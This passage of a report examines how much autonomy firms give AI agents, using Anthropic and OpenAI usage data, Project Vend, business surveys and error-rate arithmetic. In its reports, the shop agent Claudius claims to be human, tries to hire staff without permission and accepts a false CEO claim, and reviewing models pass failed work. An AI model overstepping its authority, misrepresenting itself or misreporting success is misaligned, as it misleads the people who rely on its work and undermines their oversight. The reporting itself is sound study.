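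Claude had no fixed criteria for each point on the scale, and Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare activities. Anthropic also can't tell whether the actions were real. The cryptocurrency trades may have been simulated, and many of the riskiest groups of calls were probably security tests.

### Automation in business API traffic

The Anthropic Economic Index has repeatedly measured how much API use is automated. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 77%, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task, either with little back-and-forth or with feedback as needed. In the other conversations, users are mostly learning, working on something with Claude or asking it to check their work.

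A high figure for the API is unsurprising because each record is a single prompt and response, and the prompt often comes from a program rather than a person who might discuss a draft or ask for an explanation. In the fixed invoice workflow, for example, every record would count as automated, even though ordinary code selects which invoices to pay.

The result also depends on which model does the classifying. When Appel and colleagues reclassified their August 2025 chat data with an older Claude model, the automated share fell from 49% to 45%. The Index later reported that automation on Claude.ai had fallen by four percentage points between August and November, but Anthropic had switched to a newer classifier between the two measurements. The switch could explain some or all of that fall.

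Anthropic's January 2026 report added separate measures of autonomy and success. Claude rates autonomy from 1 to 5 according to how much decision-making the user delegates. Translating a paragraph into French is highly automated but scores low on autonomy, because Claude has little to decide. In data from November 2025, about three-quarters of API use was automated, compared with less than half of chat use, but chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Businesses can therefore automate a large share of their requests while leaving the model few decisions.

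The autonomy scores are too rough to support fine distinctions. Anthropic tested its new measures against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of chat transcripts. For API traffic, it tested them on internal and synthetic data. It claims only that the measures are directionally accurate. On Claude.ai, requests for software development and for help with everyday life both scored about 3.5, although the tasks have little in common.

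Claude judged that it succeeded in 49% of API records and 67% of chats. No independent check confirms these judgments, and neither figure measures how often Claude completes work without help. An API record may capture one step in the middle of a job, and Claude can't see whether a later step corrected it, so the 49% figure doesn't mean that half of the work businesses automate goes wrong. Chat users can correct Claude until it gets the answer right, and many of the successful chats include human help.

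By February 2026, automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply", according to Anthropic's March report. The drop probably reflects a change in the sample rather than businesses taking work back from Claude. Claude Code had come to account for a large share of the sample, and it splits a coding job into many small API calls. A call from the middle of a job looks less like a complete task that someone has handed over. The automated share could therefore fall even as firms delegated larger jobs.

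Sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of API traffic in three months, as did automated trading and market monitoring.

In the same report, people who had used Claude.ai for at least six months handed over complete tasks less often than newer users and collaborated with Claude more often. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in Claude Code, where experienced users approve fewer actions individually. Experienced Claude.ai users also had a success rate about three percentage points higher on the same kind of task. Anthropic notes that people who stay for six months may be the ones whose work suits Claude, since those who gave up don't appear in the data.

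### Products and models

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic examined whether differences in autonomy come from the product or the model. On the five-point scale, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output. For example, the median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code.

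Among sessions that used Sonnet, those in Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher than the others, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The comparison is limited to one model because Opus, which is larger and better than Sonnet, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the others, which could have explained the overall gap.

That is plausible, but people also choose a product to suit how they want to work. Someone who wants to hand over a whole blog post may open Claude Code, while someone who wants to discuss each paragraph may open a chat. Part of the 0.26 points could come from these differences in users' intentions. The comparison also doesn't account for reasoning effort, which may differ between the products.

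### Data on reasoning

A few datasets record whether people used reasoning, but none identifies its causal effect on autonomy.

Anthropic (2025) studied a million Claude.ai conversations from the 11 days after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an optional "extended thinking" mode. People turned the mode on in almost 10% of conversations about tasks typical of computer science researchers and in about 8% of those about tasks typical of software developers. The overall balance between automation and collaboration hardly changed after the launch.

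Reasoning could still have had an effect. If people used extended thinking in 8% of conversations and it made automation ten percentage points more likely in those, the overall share of automation would rise by only 0.8 points. Comparing conversations with and without extended thinking wouldn't isolate its effect, because people turned the mode on for harder questions.

The June 2026 Index has the same limitation. Anthropic found that users turned on extended thinking in 34% of work conversations associated with the best-paid third of occupations and in 31% of those associated with the lowest-paid third. It also found that the kinds of output in which Claude has more autonomy tend to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. But building an app takes more text than translating a sentence and also leaves more to decide, so the correlation would exist even if extra reasoning had no effect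 on autonomy.

The largest dataset comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Reasoning models' share rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to over half by late 2025. The researchers see this partly as a sign that users increasingly want models that can handle multi-step logic and agent-style work.

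This share counts all the text that reasoning models read and write, whether or not it involves reasoning. Long requests therefore count for more, and coding requests often contain over 20,000 tokens of input, compared with an average of about 6,000 for all requests. Over the same year, programming grew from about 11% of tokens to more than half. Developers may have chosen reasoning models because they were doing more programming, or because the best new models could all reason. The study used only metadata, such as token counts and whether the model called a tool, so it couldn't measure how much people supervised the work.

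### An accidental experiment

A change to Claude Code's default reasoning effort in spring 2026 was closer to an experiment. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company lowered the default from high to medium on 4 March because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April after users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Most users had kept the medium setting, even after Anthropic made the option to change it more visible.

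The change is useful because Anthropic applied it to everyone, regardless of how hard their tasks were. Anthropic could compare interruptions, clarification questions and successful sessions before and after 4 March. People who had already chosen their own effort setting could be a comparison group. The first three weeks would give the clearest result, because on 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It fixed the bug on 10 April, three days after restoring the default, so the return to high effort is harder to study.

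Anthropic hasn't published that comparison. It reports only that medium effort scored slightly lower in its own tests and was much faster on most tasks. The complaints suggest that less reasoning made the agent worse, but they don't show how much more supervision it needed.

One customer published figures on interruptions. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) used Claude to analyse 6,852 Claude Code session files from late January to early April. The estimated length of Claude's thinking fell by 73%, while the customer's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. The number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 in the early sessions to 2.0 in mid-March.

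The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that less reasoning led to far more supervision. Thinking had already fallen by about 67% by late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Fortune (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking" earlier that month, letting the model decide how much to reason. Between mid-February and early March, interruptions rose only to 1.9 per 1,000 tool calls. Most of the increase came later, when the estimated length of thinking was roughly stable.

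In March, the customer also went from running one to three sessions at once to five to ten or more, across more projects, and the bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared near the end of the period. The estimates of thinking length are disputed. Anthropic had begun hiding Claude's thinking from users, and the head of Claude Code, posting as bcherny, replied that this affected only the display and had probably influenced the analysis. benvanik had tried to account for the hidden text by estimating its length from another field in the logs.

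## Records and trials inside AI companies

A model provider can see what a customer's agent did, but it rarely learns whether the customer kept the work. An AI company that studies its own staff can often find out, because it has both the agents' logs and the records of what happened next. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) makes fuller use of this access than any earlier study. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary, lists the study's sources as employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews.

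AI companies are also unusual employers, because their staff get new models early and many helped build them. Much of the work they measure is software, where a test can often show whether the result is right. One Anthropic employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, so heavy use there partly reflects the company's expectations. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the agents whose success they report, and outsiders can't yet check the figures. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

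### Fewer interventions per session

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic used both figures to support its claim that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. Together the figures are more convincing than either alone, since interventions can fall when people stop checking, and success can rise when people help more.

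The two figures cover different work. The intervention count averages over all sessions, while the success rate covers only tasks at the highest of four complexity levels. Claude also judged how complex each task was and whether it succeeded. If newer versions of Claude described unfinished work more convincingly, the measured success rate could rise without any real improvement. A doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, which would leave people with very different amounts of work to redo.

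The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Anthropic didn't separate the sessions by reasoning effort. Interventions could have fallen because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, because it improved Claude Code throughout the period, or because its staff had four more months of practice.

Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, had already found a similar trend in 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025:

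| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of tool calls without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Claude usually asks more questions on complex tasks, so a fall in human turns while complexity rose suggests that the agent needed less help. But someone who writes a page of instructions at the start takes fewer turns than someone who gives one instruction at a time, and may do just as much work. The mix of tasks also changed, with new features rising from 14% to 37% of use and design and planning from 1% to 10%. The tool-call figure describes the longest run in each transcript, so a typical run was shorter than 21 calls.

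For August 2025, the transcript study reports an average of 4.1 human turns, while the later study reports 5.4 interventions. The studies must have counted different things or sampled different sessions, so their results should not be read as one continuous fall from 6.2 to 3.3. A firm that wants to track interventions needs to choose a definition first and keep it.

Anthropic's engineers still supervised most of Claude's work in August 2025. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work on average. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others to mean only a quick look. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply.

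In interviews, 53 of them described how they decided what to delegate. They tended to hand over tasks whose results were easy to check, or where poor code would do little harm. They kept design decisions that depended on taste or on knowledge of the organisation. How much autonomy they gave the model therefore depended on how hard its work was to check and how much harm a mistake could do, as well as on how good the model was. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as very clever but dangerous, in a way that only someone with experience would recognise. Claude would still need that kind of expert review even if it scored better on ordinary coding tasks.

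The survey also suggests that an agent can become more independent without saving staff time. Employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise, such as building dashboards or fixing minor annoyances. Some also spent longer on tasks with Claude because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. An accounts team might similarly have its agent investigate small discrepancies the team used to ignore, and still work the same hours that month.

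### Agent hours and waiting time

By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. An employee directs interactive agents, so the figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, puts the ratio at 19 to one in the research organisation.

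The ratio measures how much people use agents, and only indirectly how independent the agents are. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that three agents working side by side for an hour count as three hours. An engineer who keeps six agents running all day therefore has a ratio of six to one, even if each agent stops every few minutes to ask a question. Six times as many hours also don't necessarily produce six times the output.

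The study does have some evidence on output. The number of code changes each engineer saved to the company's shared code rose about fivefold from December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. Engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people, which suggests that the extra code wasn't noticeably worse. A provider can't usually see this kind of outcome in a customer's records.

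The reversal rate is weaker evidence that the code was right, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change. Engineers can't read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the study's estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read one week's output. Wilmers and colleagues also acknowledge that the engineers chose when to adopt agents. Someone might have adopted them because a large project was about to start, and would have written more code anyway.

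The researchers conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. The study's best-known figure is that waiting for a person accounts for 80%, but reports differ on what this is a percentage of. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports it as 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, while in the summary of the same article it is 80% of session delays. If an hour-long session contained ten minutes of delays, 80% of the delays would be eight minutes, while 80% of the session would be 48.

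The figure almost certainly refers to elapsed time. The Korean summary and Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, both describe it as a share of interactive session time. Hochstein writes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

On that reading, a faster model would save little time. In a 100-minute session, the agent works for 20 minutes and waits for 80, so a model that worked instantly would save only 20 minutes. Slower, more careful reasoning might not lengthen the session either. If higher effort doubled the agent's working time, the session would take no longer overall if better decisions removed a quarter of the waiting. Anthropic could test this by comparing waiting times at different effort settings, but the published results describe only how agents and staff work together in general.

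Waiting time is a poor measure of supervision, though. An agent that asks a question at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m. the next day has waited 15 hours, even if the answer took a minute to write. Hochstein points out that the study contains no discussion of whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The accounts department pays for the clerk's time, but an idle agent costs it almost nothing unless a payment is late.

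Other results come closer to measuring that time. The share of interactive Claude sessions that employees spent on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to manage them, rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff. One engineer set up an agent to sort through requests from other agents. Another complained that agents present trivial requests as emergencies, so the person has to work out which ones matter. A count of interventions would not include the work of deciding which agent to answer first.

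The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase comes from the company's growth, and some may come from people spending more time on decisions while agents write the code. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on technical expertise. They seem to think agents can replace people who carry out well-defined tasks, but not yet people who decide what the tasks should be.

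### Unaided research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures more directly how much work the company's agents finish alone. It estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

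This is close to the measure most firms need, verified unaided completion, which is the share of assigned tasks that an agent finishes without intervention and an independent check finds correct. How close it is depends on how success was checked. Researchers would have caught many of the errors if they tested the results or used them in later experiments. But if a model judged success from the agent's transcript, the estimate could be too high. In *CoworkerBench*, the reviewing models approved most of the failed workdays they read.

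The rate also depends on which tasks people give agents. If researchers assigned equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, agents would complete 52% of them at OpenAI's success rates. If experience led the researchers to make monitoring three-quarters of the total, the rate would rise to 65.5% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust an agent more may instead give it harder tasks, which would hide some of its progress.

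Assuming the same slope as GPT-5's, METR's curve implies that a model with a 27-hour time horizon should complete about 85% of three-hour tasks. On the same curve, OpenAI's 46% implies a horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly a tenth as long. Part of the gap may be because METR times newcomers, who take longer than researchers who already know the project, and because METR's tasks are more clearly specified than real requests.

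The speed of improvement matches METR's estimates much better than the success rates do. Going from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9, which on the same curve corresponds to a horizon 3.7 times as long. Over the seven months from March to October, that is a doubling about every 3.7 months, very close to METR's estimate of 3.6. The match is partly luck, since a different slope would give a different answer. But it is some evidence that the progress METR measures carries over to real work, even though the agents complete much less of that work than we would expect from METR's horizons.

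The increase can't be credited to reasoning alone. OpenAI's models improved in many ways between March and October, and its researchers had seven months to learn what to delegate and how to ask for it. To isolate the effect of reasoning, OpenAI would have to run the same model at low and high reasoning effort on a random sample of real tasks and compare how many it completed unaided at each setting.

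An ordinary firm also couldn't afford to use agents as OpenAI does. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some used as much as $23,000 a day. With that budget, researchers can run several attempts at once or use the highest effort setting for everything. A firm with less to spend might see a lower completion rate from the same model.

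The range from 79% to 25% may be more useful to a business than the 46% average. A firm that knew only the average might require approval for everything, while one that measured each kind of task separately could let the agent monitor systems with light supervision and keep an engineer on the serving code. An agent that misses one in five problems with an expensive training run could still be costly.

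### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic has also had Claude run a small real business, a shop in its San Francisco office. It ran this trial, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings. Willison's *Project Vend* describes the first version, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and selling them to staff. The model could take notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service.

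The agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, was good at finding suppliers but lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, but thought a better set-up and better models could fix most of the failures.

In the second phase, Anthropic changed both. By December 2025, the shop had expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss had become rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes so many changes that the profits can't show how much the new models contributed:

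| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Tools | Notes, web search, Slack, control of prices | Added customer records, the cost of each item in stock, a web browser, payment links and reminders |
| Procedures | Quoted prices and delivery times without much checking | Had to research both before quoting |
| Management | One agent running the whole shop | A "CEO" agent to set targets and approve financial decisions, and a separate agent for branded goods |

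Anthropic considers the procedures among the most effective changes. When Claudius had to check costs and delivery times, its prices rose and its promises became more realistic. The inventory system made losses less likely by always showing what each item had cost. These changes improved the business largely by giving Claudius better information and, in some respects, less discretion.

Part of the improvement may have come from easier customers, because employees who had spent months trying to trick Claudius eventually grew tired of pressing it for discounts. Anthropic then invited Wall Street Journal reporters to test both versions of the shop, and the reporters also found ways to get things for free.

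The CEO agent shows that adding a second agent isn't the same as adding supervision. After it arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But the CEO agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale. It rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects the shop may have made money despite the CEO agent. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses.

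The agent for branded goods was more useful, probably because it had a clearly separate job. Claudius could then concentrate on food and drink.

People still had to step in when the agents exceeded their authority or didn't know the rules. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the CEO agent was ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no permission to hire anyone. Claudius also accepted a false claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the real CEO, so Anthropic's staff had to take back control. These incidents resemble the failures to hold back in *CoworkerBench*, but they involved real customers.

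Anthropic let Claudius collect payments but gave it no access to a system for making them, so a person had to approve every purchase. Staff also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Anthropic says the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". The shop's profits show that the whole arrangement worked better, but showing that the agent needed less help would require a record of how many hours that support took in each phase.

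Project Vend doesn't compare a reasoning model with one that can't reason, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had an optional extended thinking mode. A fairer test of reasoning would run two shops at the same time, with the same model, tools and rules but different effort settings, and swap the settings every few weeks. Anthropic had two machines in San Francisco by the second phase, so it could have tried this with customers from the same office. It would have needed to record profits, mistakes and the minutes people spent sorting out problems at each machine.

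## Surveys and interviews with businesses

Few firms keep records as detailed as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and even good records rarely show why a firm makes its agent stop for approval. Researchers can find out by asking the people who build and use agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 engineering teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

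### Short runs and fixed workflows

In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used fixed workflows. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each stage but can't change the order or the goal. Under Anthropic's definition, this would be closer to a workflow than an agent. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

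The percentages are rough. Every question was optional, and only 60 people answered the one about steps, so even with a random sample the true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 79%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through a Berkeley conference and online course, an industry meetup and social media. They think their own professional networks are probably overrepresented, and they recommend treating the results as evidence of how teams work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

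The paper's abstract also states that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". That figure comes from 31 people, who could choose several methods; 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. So 74% used human checks, whether or not they relied on them most. The figure also combines testing before release with approval during use. An accounts department that tested its agent for a month and then let it pay invoices alone could give the same answer as one that approves every payment.

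### Why teams limit autonomy

Engineers limited their agents mostly because they couldn't be sure the work was right. 38% named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development priority, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. A firm's lawyers might have ranked these differently.

Checking was difficult because 15 of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. Coding agents can at least run a program's tests, but when the insurance agent makes a mistake, the team may not find out until the mistake causes a financial loss or delays approval of a patient's treatment. Several teams also found that errors increased as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data.

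The teams responded by limiting the damage an agent could do. One agent investigated software failures but couldn't change the live system, so it wrote bug reports for engineers. Another had the same access rights as the employee using it. Two teams had a model rate its confidence in each response, then sent the low-confidence responses to experts along with a random sample of the rest. Agents that dealt with customers had some of the tightest restrictions, including required approval at critical steps, because their mistakes could lose the firm money and trust.

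Speed and cost were less of an obstacle. About two-thirds of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the pay of the experts it helped. So most teams could have let their agents reason for longer. Ten teams said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all of which can reason before they answer. Access to reasoning didn't remove the need for limits, but the study doesn't compare reasoning effort settings, so it can't show whether more reasoning would have let teams relax those limits.

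### When a better model breaks a working system

Installing a better model can make a working agent perform worse, because engineers fit the agent's prompts, harness and tests to the old model's behaviour. One team therefore had to keep older models running alongside newer ones.

Suppose an accounts department's old model overlooked small differences between invoices and orders, so an engineer told it to report every discrepancy. A newer, more careful model might follow that instruction literally and send the clerk every invoice with a one-penny rounding difference. The clerk would then have more work until someone rewrote the prompt, even though the new model is better at reading invoices. Raising the effort setting could cause similar problems.

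Of the 20 teams, 14 used models without further training, partly because teams that train a model on their own data may have to repeat the work when the provider releases a new version. A cautious firm may also require approvals again while it tests the new version, so the autonomy it grants can fall just after the model's ability rises.

### What a ten-step limit means

Pan and colleagues report how many steps agents took before a person intervened, but they don't separate the reasons for short runs. A short run may mean that the model would make mistakes if it continued, that the firm won't let it continue, or that it has finished. An agent that answers employees' questions about holiday pay may need only four steps. More than 90% of the deployed agents served people, so many runs probably ended because the agent had an answer.

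At least some runs were short because engineers were cautious. In interviews, they said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs took time. Research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed agents, which suggests that models could often have continued for longer. However, failures during long runs may be why some prototypes never reached customers.

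The most likely explanation is that firms were cautious because models made mistakes that were expensive to detect, and that many of the tasks were short anyway. The survey can't show how much each cause contributed. A firm could find out for its own agent by rerunning old jobs without the limit and asking an expert to check the results. If the agent usually finishes within ten steps, the limit hardly matters, but if it continues past ten and gets the work right, the firm is being more cautious than it needs to be.

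Weak models are probably less of a reason for firms' caution now, because METR's estimate of the longest time horizon of any model has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-5's release in August 2025. But firms may keep many of their limits if checking the models' work is still expensive.

### What firms reported in late 2026

The more recent *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the interviews were anonymous, and the researchers chose US customers for variety, from law firms to trucking companies, rather than to represent the economy.

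Firms seem most willing to hand over routine information gathering and reporting. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every site each morning and write a daily progress report for clients. An agent now does this, and the manager spends the time discussing more important problems with clients, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study.

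Firms keep people involved where the work requires judgement. At one law firm, AI writes first drafts of some documents, and junior and senior lawyers review them together. The firm set this up partly because junior lawyers who no longer write the drafts still need to learn what a good one looks like. Review also catches ordinary mistakes. The chief investment officer of another company found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions.

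Another company uses an agent to compare applications with its policies before a person reviews them. The company hoped each reviewer would handle twice as many cases, which would let it cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire the following year by more than 90%. Some reviewers now finish a case in two minutes, while others take more than ten. They all use the same agent, so the difference probably comes from the cases or the reviewers. Managers have considered offering gift cards to speed reviewers up.

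A two-minute review may be efficient, or the reviewer may be accepting the agent's opinion, which a randomised trial suggests is a serious possibility. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If each decision had two options and the agent had no influence, they would have chosen it about half the time. When a firm reports that a person reviews every decision, that person may therefore be adding much less independent judgement than the policy implies.

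### Working tools that firms don't use

Several projects stalled after someone had built a working tool. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an account of the same interviews in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes a law firm where a developer took less than a week to build an agent that checks for conflicts of interest. Lawyers could ask for a check in ordinary language, and the agent would run the firm's existing software. But the new process moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who handle conflict checks. The staff objected, and the firm went back to the old process.

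An accountant used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' pension contributions reached the right investment funds, a job that could take 80 hours by hand. Colleagues liked the prototype, but the company needed an outside supplier to build the final version, and months later nobody was using it. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, then dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them.

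More reasoning would not have solved any of these problems, because the law firm needed to agree who would do which work and the manufacturer needed people who could answer customers. As models improve, such tools become easier to build, so firms may run into these problems more often.

Employees can also have good reasons not to help their firms adopt AI. Firms often need their experts to write the prompts, design the workflow and judge the results of a system that could replace them. One executive found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week that AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Of the uses whose benefits interviewees described clearly, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and only 7% directly benefited employees.

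The uses that interviewees found most valuable often involved reorganising work. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that one person could take a product much further alone. Others merged the jobs of finding new customers and looking after existing ones. This is plausible evidence that firms get more from agents when they redesign jobs, but it relies on interviewees' own accounts of both the changes and the benefits, and managers who have just reorganised a department have some reason to see the change as worthwhile.

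Pan and colleagues interviewed engineers, who described technical problems, while Anthropic interviewed executives, managers and other employees, who described problems with staff and organisation. The contrast between their findings therefore doesn't establish that reliability is no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic's interviewees also came from its own customers, which were unlikely to include companies that had tried Claude and given up.

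### Surveys with larger samples

Larger surveys give widely different estimates of how many firms let agents act alone, because their questions differ. Fortune (2025) reported on a Harvard Business Review survey in which only 6% of companies fully trusted agents with core processes. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, reports that 40% let AI act without human approval, at least to some degree. Both figures could be right, since a firm might let an agent send meeting reminders without trusting it to run payroll.

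Some questions also mix what firms do with what they plan to do. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said their firms either let agents make some changes to live systems without human review or were preparing to allow it within a year. A firm that still has people review every change could therefore count towards the 56%. The figure was 75% in July, and it probably fell so much in one month partly because different people answered.

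PYMNTS (2026), which covers the payments industry, found an even larger change in the opposite direction. The share of chief product officers who refused to give agents "meaningful autonomy" fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. Both percentages would fit a sample of 60 people, with 59 refusing in August and 38 in November. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance even in a small sample, but some respondents may have changed what they count as "meaningful".

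Companies that sell agents have an interest in making them look popular. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, surveyed 500 senior executives and found that 65% of their organisations already used agents and all 500 planned to expand their use that year. If just 1% of companies had no such plans, a random sample of 500 would be unanimous less than 1% of the time, so CrewAI probably reached people who were already enthusiastic. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* claims that 57% of organisations use agents for work with several stages, and 16% for processes that span several teams. Neither figure measures how often a person has to approve a stage.

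Some surveys openly limit their sample to companies already interested in agents. Deloitte questioned 501 senior people at US companies between April and June 2026, and included only companies that were at least piloting agents. This sample is suitable for studying how companies prepare for agents, but it can't show how many companies use them. Deloitte also reports that about 80% of surveyed organisations lack mature controls for agents, such as clear rules on which decisions need human approval. Without such rules, two managers at the same company could give different answers about what its agents may do.

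University research is less commercial but still has ties to the industry. Google helped fund MIT IPC's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which drew on interviews and meetings with more than 50 organisations, and Amazon, Google and IBM were among the companies that supported Pan and colleagues' work. *Humans in the Loop* found that the benefits of AI tools that workers adopt for themselves are hard to measure because they vary so widely. An official survey of randomly chosen firms would be more informative than any of these, particularly if it asked whether an agent may take specific actions without approval, such as paying an invoice or refunding a customer.

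Survey and interview answers depend on what people know and remember. An executive may know the approval policy but not how often staff ignore it, and can't report time savings that employees conceal. An engineer asked how many steps an agent takes might give the typical number or the maximum. A manager would find it even harder to judge what reasoning has contributed, because the firm may have changed its model, prompts and staff training at the same time.

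## Errors and the cost of supervision

The engineers whom Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents mainly because they couldn't be sure the work was right. Whether such limits are worthwhile depends on how often an agent makes mistakes over a whole job and how well people catch them.

### How errors build up

If each step of an n-step job succeeds independently with probability q, and one wrong step ruins the result, the job succeeds with probability q^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 50-step job correctly about 60% of the time and a 100-step job about 37% of the time. To finish the 50-step job correctly 90% of the time, it would have to get 99.8% of its steps right.

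This estimate is too pessimistic when agents can recover from errors. Suppose the invoice agent corrects half of its wrong steps before they do harm. Its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 60% to about 78%.

Errors that share a cause can lower the success rate again. An agent that misreads the supplier's name may open the wrong order, check the invoice against that same order and find no mismatch. If this happens so often that the agent repairs only a tenth of its wrong steps, its success rate is about 64%, so a forecast of 78% would be much too high.

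Shared causes can also help, because errors that cluster in a few difficult jobs leave more jobs free of errors. Suppose the agent gets every step right on half of the firm's jobs and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes 68% of 50-step jobs correctly, instead of the 60% it would complete if it were 99% accurate on every job. A firm therefore can't use the accuracy of single steps to calculate how often whole jobs succeed, and has to measure that directly.

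### When review pays for itself

Let f be the share of jobs the agent gets wrong, d the share of those that a reviewer catches, L the loss from each error that gets through, and c the cost of a review. Without review, the firm loses f × L per job on average. With review, it pays c and still loses f × (1 − d) × L. Review therefore pays when:

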